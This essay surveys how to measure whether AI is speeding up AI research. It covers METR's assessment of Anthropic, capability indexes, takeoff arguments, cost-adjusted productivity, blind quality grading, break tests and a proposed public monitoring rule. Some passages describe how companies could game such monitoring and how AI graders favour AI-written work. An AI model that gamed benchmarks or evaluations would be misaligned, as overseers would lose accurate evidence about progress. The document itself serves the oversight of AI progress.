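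METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the old rate is 1, the new rate is 1.9, and 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Strictly, the speed-up factor compares today's pace with what it would be today without AI. Other causes supply the remaining 0.18, so the pace without AI would be 1.18 and the factor is 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. The uncertainty in the growth estimate matters far more than the difference between 1.6 and 1.7. With the same 80%, the ends of the confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.4 times the old pace, and the estimate that includes all developers gives 1.3.

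The 80% figure is a judgement, not a measurement. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. But it thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. At that time, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

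Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

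METR disclosed other limits. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and other research. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

Even so, the assessment corrected Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already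 have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That threshold is exactly 2, which is hard to apply when the best available estimate ranges from 1.5 to 2.8.

### What a capability index measures

An index like AECI combines many benchmarks because no single one stays useful for long. In the method that Epoch AI published for its own index, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

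where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Benchmarks become saturated when models get nearly everything right, and METR warns that this is increasingly true of those Anthropic uses. Under the formula, going from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 51%, so a lucky answer or two near the top can look like a large advance. Saturation can also hide a real advance. If 2% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%, and so does every better model after it. Developers can add harder benchmarks, but then the newest part of the trend depends on the few tests that are still hard enough.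 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the research abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure as they improve.

Tuning a model to benchmarks raises its scores more than it improves its other work. A constant amount of tuning shifts the trend line in scores up but does not make it steeper. A company would have to tune its models more and more to make progress falsely appear to accelerate.

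Likewise, if training compute triples every year and nobody improves the algorithms, the index still rises steadily, and its slope increases only if compute starts growing faster. METR's finding about compute is therefore the right test of whether compute explains a change in slope. It is less helpful for explaining a single jump, because a company can put more of its existing computing into one unusually large model. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than the Opus models that preceded them.

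Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data from public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. The unreleased models in METR's data continue the steep rise, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who can test only public models would have missed this continued rise.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a mixture of the two, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well. If AI accounts for 80% of that change in slope, it has raised the pace to 1.5 times the old one instead of 1.7. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models are early versions of public ones, because their dates match and their scores are within two points. If so, the chart has fewer independent data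 points than it seems to.

Even a perfect index would cover only tasks with clear answers. METR is unsure how well the results apply to messier work, which includes much research.

### Whether a takeoff has begun

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its own safety policy, and Cotra believes it already has. Her main argument, which has three steps, is that doubling overall progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast.

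1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress in one. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times the normal rate.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and their contributions multiply, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
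3. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that it has now reached about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. If AI lets researchers do ten days' work in one, and better models keep raising that number, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and places the finding several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid takeoff by the AI Futures Project. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

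The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that the evaluators' hopes biased the result.

Working through Cotra's steps in reverse gives a less dramatic result. In its July note, METR put the gain in researchers' output at roughly 2.3 to 2.9 times. Taking the square root gives algorithms that improve 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Averaging that with unchanged growth in compute gives overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, the lowest figure METR said would not surprise it. The code data are from April to June, and AI may have become much more helpful by October. If it did not, either something besides AI explains part of the acceleration or this simple model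 of research is wrong.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, suggests what else might explain it. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic showed no such change in 2024, but had a very similar one in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic's acceleration could be the effect of the same training method arriving later.

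METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why progress has stayed fast since then. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, at a time when AI agents could do little research, so a lasting speedup is not enough to show that AI caused it, even though the gains from a new method might be expected to run out. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with 80%, so the public evidence cannot rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

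Davidson accepts METR's finding but separates two conclusions that people draw from it. He thinks it clearly shows that full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed. It is only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating by itself, because that depends on a loop with three stages:

- Better AI provides more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to.
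- More labour produces more research overall. He has changed his mind only a little here, because computing could still become a bottleneck later. Some methods may also work only at a larger scale, in which case progress would have to wait for bigger training runs.
- More research produces better AI. This also looks somewhat stronger, since recent effort has paid off more than expected.

Davidson adds that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should instead raise their estimate for the last stage, because something must have made research produce results faster.

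Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by 15%. Cotra's estimate seems to fall well short of that threshold. On METR's chart, dprkay reads the recent trend as 29 points a year. If AI's help grew from nothing to tenfold over those 29 points, each point added about 8%, which is close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. The comparison is rough, because AECI and the Epoch index may use different scales and the tenfold figure is a guess.

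Index scores over the next year should help show which explanation is right. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, Anthropic's line will steepen again soon. If the company has only caught up with a training method that OpenAI adopted earlier, the line should stay straight at its new slope. A straight line would not prove that AI contributes nothing, because AI could be offsetting the growing difficulty of research. A second steepening would be much harder to explain without AI, provided that training compute had not started growing faster and scores on the benchmarks could still rise.

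## Combining indicators and testing them for false alarms

A capability index can show that AI models are improving faster but not why, and every other type of indicator has its own gap. Analysts can reduce the problem by combining measures that go wrong for different reasons. Chan and colleagues make this case for metrics inside AI companies, and it applies to public data too. Paper counts and embedding distances can both mislead when AI writes the text, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Agreement between the rate of solved problems and the computing needed to reach a fixed test score would be stronger evidence, because making papers easier to write affects neither.

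The table rates each family of indicators on the five tests. The ratings are judgements, and a well-designed measure can score higher than the rest of its family.

| Family | Tracks knowledge | Responds quickly | Long baseline | Hard to game | Covers unpublished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper counts | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Adopters compared with non-adopters | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
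| Citations and disruption | Fair | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Novelty and diversity of text | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Patents | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Solved problems and records | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Randomised trials | Poor | Fair | Good (control group) | Good | Fair |
| Surveys and usage logs | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Company research metrics | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |
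| Capability indexes | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |

No single family of indicators both tracks knowledge well and covers unpublished work well. Monitoring therefore requires both public results that outsiders can check and figures from inside companies. Paper counts and usage logs can help identify what to examine more closely.

Market prices could provide evidence about unpublished research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests watching the cost of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year but then rose 30% in four months. If AI workers became much more valuable, companies would bid up the price of the chips that run them, even if they kept their research secret. Chip prices are hard to fake, but ordinary demand for coding agents also affects them.

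### Results per dollar

Papers per researcher is a poor measure of productivity because it ignores the other resources that research uses. In *How do you define and measure research productivity?*, Abramo and D'Angelo (2014) define productivity as economists do, as the value of output divided by the cost of the labour and capital used to produce it. In a later essay for the OECD, they show why average quality is no substitute. Suppose two universities have the same staff and budget. One publishes 100 papers with 10 citations each. The other publishes 100 such papers and another 100 with 5 citations each. The second university's average is 25% lower, but it received 50% more citations on the same budget.

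They measure value by citations, which AI now distorts. A version for the present would use a direct quality weight and count AI as a cost:

productivity = (number of results × average quality) / (cost of researchers + equipment and computing + AI use)

A measure that leaves out the cost of AI would attribute the machines' work to people, and that cost is no longer small. In mid-August 2026, the 10% of OpenAI researchers who used AI most each used more than $7,000 worth a day at list prices, or more than $1.75 million over 250 workdays. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

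The following numbers are illustrative.

| | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 100 | none |
| Papers | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| Papers per researcher | 2 | 3 | +50% |
| Average quality | 1.0 | 0.8 | −20% |
| Quality-weighted results | 200 | 240 | +20% |
| Cost of researchers | $20 million | $20 million | none |
| Equipment and computing | $10 million | $12 million | +20% |
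| AI use | $0 | $8 million | new |
| Total cost | $30 million | $40 million | +33% |
| Results per $1 million | 6.7 | 6.0 | −10% |

Research in this laboratory has become 20% faster and 10% less productive. Analysts should report both figures, because a company that spends enough can speed up its research while getting less from each dollar.

People and AI can be compared directly on a single well-defined task. METR estimated from interviews that a 1% improvement on the nanoGPT speedrun takes about 16 hours of skilled labour, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then ran AI agents on the same task and counted the cost of their experiments as well as the price of the AI itself. The experiments made up 70–90% of the total in most runs. The agents were better value than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model.

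Even a cost-adjusted measure can raise a false alarm. Abramo and D'Angelo found that the productivity of Italian science professors rose 46.6% between 2009–2012 and 2013–2016, long before researchers were using AI chatbots. They credit new rules that tied funding and promotion to performance, including publication metrics. Some of the rise may have been real, but professors who need citations for promotion also have reason to write more papers and cite their colleagues.

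### Measuring quality without relying on prose or citations

Acceptance by a journal or conference, a common stand-in for quality, can't show whether quality is changing. The AI conference ICLR accepted about 32% of the papers it reviewed in 2024 and 2025. If it accepted the same share of the 40,458 papers under review for 2027, it would accept about 12,900, more than the total it reviewed for 2025.

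A better method is to draw random samples of papers from before and after AI, mix them, and have experts grade them without seeing names or dates. AI-era wording might reveal which papers are newer, so the organisers could first reduce every paper to the same short form, listing its claim, method and evidence. Because experts grade old and new papers together, any change in their standards affects both. Random selection prevents the selective reporting that Kirgis and colleagues warn about in ordinary blind review.

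Expert reviewers disagree a great deal about the same papers. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) fitted a statistical model to ICLR's first-round ratings. They estimate that two readings of the same paper correlated 0.27 in 2023 and 0.19 for 2027, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they simulated the 2027 conference twice with different reviewers, the second run accepted 47% of the papers that the first had accepted, compared with the 32% expected if papers were picked at random. The decline up to 2025 seems to have happened because fewer papers stood out and more sat close to the acceptance line. Careless reviewing does not seem to explain it, since ratings of the same paper were no more scattered than before.

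Letting graders talk to one another does not solve this. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same 882 papers in 2021, their average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion within each committee and 0.586 afterwards. Organisers can estimate how noisy their own graders are without a second committee. *The Review Lottery* (2026) does this using ordinary review data, and its simulation with three reviewers per paper matches the 23% of decisions on which the 2021 committees disagreed.

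Noisy ratings matter less when tracking research quality than when judging a single paper, because tracking requires only the average quality of each year's papers. Suppose experts read 500 papers from each of two years, once each. The standard error of the difference between the years is then √(2/500), or about 0.06 standard deviations of a rating, which is small enough to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. At the three hours per reading that Arbuzov and colleagues use, the work would take 3,000 hours, or one and a half working years, compared with an estimated 188 working years for the first round of ICLR 2027 reviews. When graders disagree this much, reading many papers once is better than reading a few papers three times. Averaging doesn't remove biases that graders share, such as a taste for confident claims.

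AI graders cost much less than human graders and agree with one another more. In *APRES* (2026), committees of AI reviewers were more consistent than the human committees at NeurIPS. But consistent graders can still be wrong. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had generated from puzzles in their own preprints, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. No AI grader's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality, and the AI graders rated nearly everything as fairly good. Common novelty measures were little better than chance at picking which of two hypotheses a scientist would call more novel.

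The AI judges also favoured AI-written hypotheses. On a scale from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these an average of 6.67 for novelty and the scientists' own 4.36. If the share of AI-written ideas in the literature rose from zero to half, this judge's average would rise from 4.36 to about 5.5, even if the ideas were no more novel. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) cites evidence that AI graders can be biased against older research, which would also create a false rise. It also reports that AI graders' scores are about as good when based on only the title and abstract, which suggests the scores may depend more on presentation than on evidence.

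AI does better at finding specific faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined score for correctness, importance and evidence, a reviewer running on GPT-5.2 got 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. However, criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for different human reviewers, so three AI reviewers are less useful than three independent ones.

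Other checks rely less on anyone's taste:

- Machine checking works for formal proofs, and in computational fields software can compare the numbers in a paper with the recorded outputs. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI judge examined 135 agent-written papers four times each. Only 21 passed the test of research integrity, which covered such matters, and none also passed the tests of completeness and scientific standard.
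- Replication means that someone else repeats the work. When METR re-ran the final programs from its nanoGPT trial, the gains that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had apparently made disappeared. Those agents had been chasing random variation in training times.
- Reuse means that several unrelated groups adopt a method, dataset or program within a fixed time, such as a year.

A simple quality weight is the share of sampled papers that pass checking, multiplied by those papers' average grade. The 20% fall in the laboratory example could happen if the share that passed dropped from 90% to 80% and the average grade fell by 10%, since (0.8 / 0.9) × 0.9 = 0.8. Reuse takes longer to measure, so analysts could use it later to test whether the grades were right.

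### Testing for a break

Once a series measures something worthwhile, analysts need to decide whether it has sped up. The usual method has six steps:

1. Fit a trend to the data from before AI could have had much effect. Use logarithms if the series normally grows by a percentage.
2. Fix the date of the possible break before looking at later data.
3. Estimate how much the slope changed after that date, allowing for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs.
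4. Repeat the test with false dates in the earlier data, where AI cannot have caused a break. These are placebo tests.
5. Repeat it on fields where people use AI little.
6. Work out how large a change the test could have missed.

Fixing the date in advance matters because each extra date that analysts try raises the odds of a false alarm. Bekkerman and colleagues tested for a break in topic diversity in the health sciences. A break in 2022 had a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a change this large would appear by chance 3% of the time. Moving the break to 2023 lowered the p-value to 0.002, well below their threshold of 0.01. They attribute the later date to publication delays, which is plausible, but the result would be more convincing if they had predicted that date.

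Real changes can also appear at different times in different measures. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024. It dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete, to October 2024. Analysts can allow for this by stating in advance how long they expect each series to lag.

Placebo tests can expose false precision. Bekkerman and colleagues tested five false dates in each of five fields using yearly averages, and found no significant break in topic diversity. When they instead resampled 5.5 million comparisons between papers, every field had a break with a p-value below 0.0002, even when they put the date in 2019. Millions of comparisons give a precise estimate of each year's average, but they don't show how much that average normally varies from year to year, and a test of trend has a sample of only 11 years.

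More placebo series are available outside publishing. METR points to a Santa Fe database of costs for 66 technologies, where the plotted series end in 2013. If costs followed steady trends, a sound test at the 5% level would find a break in about three of the 66 series. If it found fifteen, analysts should not trust it on data from 2026.

In high-energy physics, experiment can serve as a comparison field for theory. Contaldi's figures imply that the growth rate of theory papers rose by 20.5 percentage points relative to that of experimental papers between 2025 and 2026. New arXiv rules that affected both branches equally could not explain that gap, but AI making papers easier to write could. Because some researchers in almost every field now use AI, such comparisons show only the effect of heavier use.

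The last step keeps people from being reassured when a test finds no change only because it was too weak to detect one. Suppose a series grows 10% a year and typically strays 5% from its trend, so analysts treat a gap of 10% as notable. If growth doubles to 20%, the series will be 9% above its old path after one year and 19% above it after two. The test would probably miss the doubling for the whole first year.

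Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also looked for a change, by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data on AI capabilities and comparing how well they predicted later scores, mainly over the next six months. For three of four measures, a straight line did worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent releases had created a false speed-up. If a company starts releasing a model every two months instead of every six, the best public model on an average day is newer, so a daily chart rises faster for a while even if research has not sped up.

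### Correcting for many tests

A monitor that tests many series will find breaks by accident. If 20 independent series have not changed and analysts test each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 series must then pass at 5% / 20, or 0.25%, which lowers the overall chance of a false alarm to 4.9%.

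The correction makes real changes harder to detect. A real change three times as large as its standard error would pass a 5% test about 85% of the time, but would pass the 0.25% test used for 20 series only about 49% of the time. With three series, the threshold would be 1.7% and the chance of detection about 73%. It is therefore better to choose a few main series in advance and treat the rest as background. Analysts who repeat the tests every quarter also need to spread the 5% across those repeats, or they will eventually get a false alarm.

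No correction helps if all the series share an error. If investors put much more money into AI, the numbers of papers, patents and solved problems could all rise without any gain in research productivity, and all 20 tests might pass.

### A decision rule

The rule proposed here gives one vote to each of three groups of evidence:

- Checkable public results, such as the solution rate on a random sample of open problems. These miss secret work and favour fields where checking is easy.
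- Quality-weighted results from blind grading and replication, reported along with results per dollar. These depend on graders' judgement and take months to collect.
- Progress inside AI companies, such as the computing needed to reach a fixed score on tests that outsiders keep secret. These figures have short baselines, and companies have a stake in them.

Each group would have one main series, and its 5% false-alarm allowance would cover a full year of checks. The votes would lead to one of three public statements:

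| Statement | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Worth investigating | Paper counts, usage logs, surveys or a single new model depart from trend |
| Probable acceleration | At least two of the three groups break upwards, comparison fields do not, and no change in rules or definitions explains it |
| Confirmed acceleration | The faster pace lasts another year, and quality holds up in fresh samples |

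If each of the three groups has a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the chance that two or more raise a false alarm in the same year is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If each group has a 70% chance of detecting a real acceleration, at least two will detect it 78% of the time. Requiring two of the three groups to agree would therefore produce fewer false alarms and detect more real accelerations than relying on one. Errors are never fully independent, so the true false-alarm rate would be higher. If a shared cause produced false alarms in all three groups in 3% of years, the rate would be at least 3%.

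Surveys don't count toward the combined result because the conclusion would depend too much on whose estimate one believes. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers thought the Mythos model made them about 4 times as productive, while Ryan Greenblatt estimated 1.6 times. Todd calculates that the lower figure would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

A single model isn't enough to establish an acceleration either. Todd noted that Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two, but thought the most likely explanation was chance or an unusually large training run, and proposed waiting for the next one or two big releases. His caution was reasonable on the evidence available, but METR's later data on unreleased models showed that waiting for public ones loses time. Governments and companies should therefore start preparing when an acceleration is probable, since waiting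 another year for confirmation could be far too long in a takeoff.

None of the three statements implies that AI is the cause. To show that it is, researchers would need evidence that staff, computing and budgets did not start growing faster at the same time, or an estimate of how much they contributed.

Anyone planning to rely on the rule should first run it on data from 2010 to 2021, when it should raise no alarms apart from a brief one or two during the pandemic. They could then add an artificial speed-up to the same data, for example by doubling the growth rate from 2018 onward, and record how long the rule takes to detect it. Company measures do not go back that far, so this would test only the two public groups.

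### Who could run it

An independent institute could run the public parts now, since lists of problems, papers and graders are available to outsiders. The company part needs access that only a contract or a law can guarantee. OpenAI has said that it and other AI companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, which would go further than confidential reporting.

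Companies would have to share at least the following:

- the date, training compute and test scores of every major internal model, released or not
- spending on staff, experiments and AI use, with AI priced in the same way each year
- a log of research projects, including failures, from which auditors could draw random samples
- any change in how the company defines or collects these figures

Industry-wide totals would protect commercial secrets but could hide the most important event, a sharp speed-up at one company. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace while the others stayed the same, the total would rise by only 20%. Auditors therefore need figures for each company, even if the public sees only a combined result and the statement based on it.

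Publishing the rule prevents analysts from adjusting it to get the answer they want, but it also shows companies what to aim for. A company that wants to impress investors could train its models on the listed problems. One that would face new duties after a finding of "probable acceleration" could delay a release or move spending into another category. Analysts could publish the method and thresholds but keep the sampled problems and papers secret until after each round. To prove they hadn't changed the sample, they could start by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can recompute once the full list is public. Replacing some of the problems each year would limit what companies learn from earlier rounds, but the old and new sets would need to overlap enough to keep the trend comparable.
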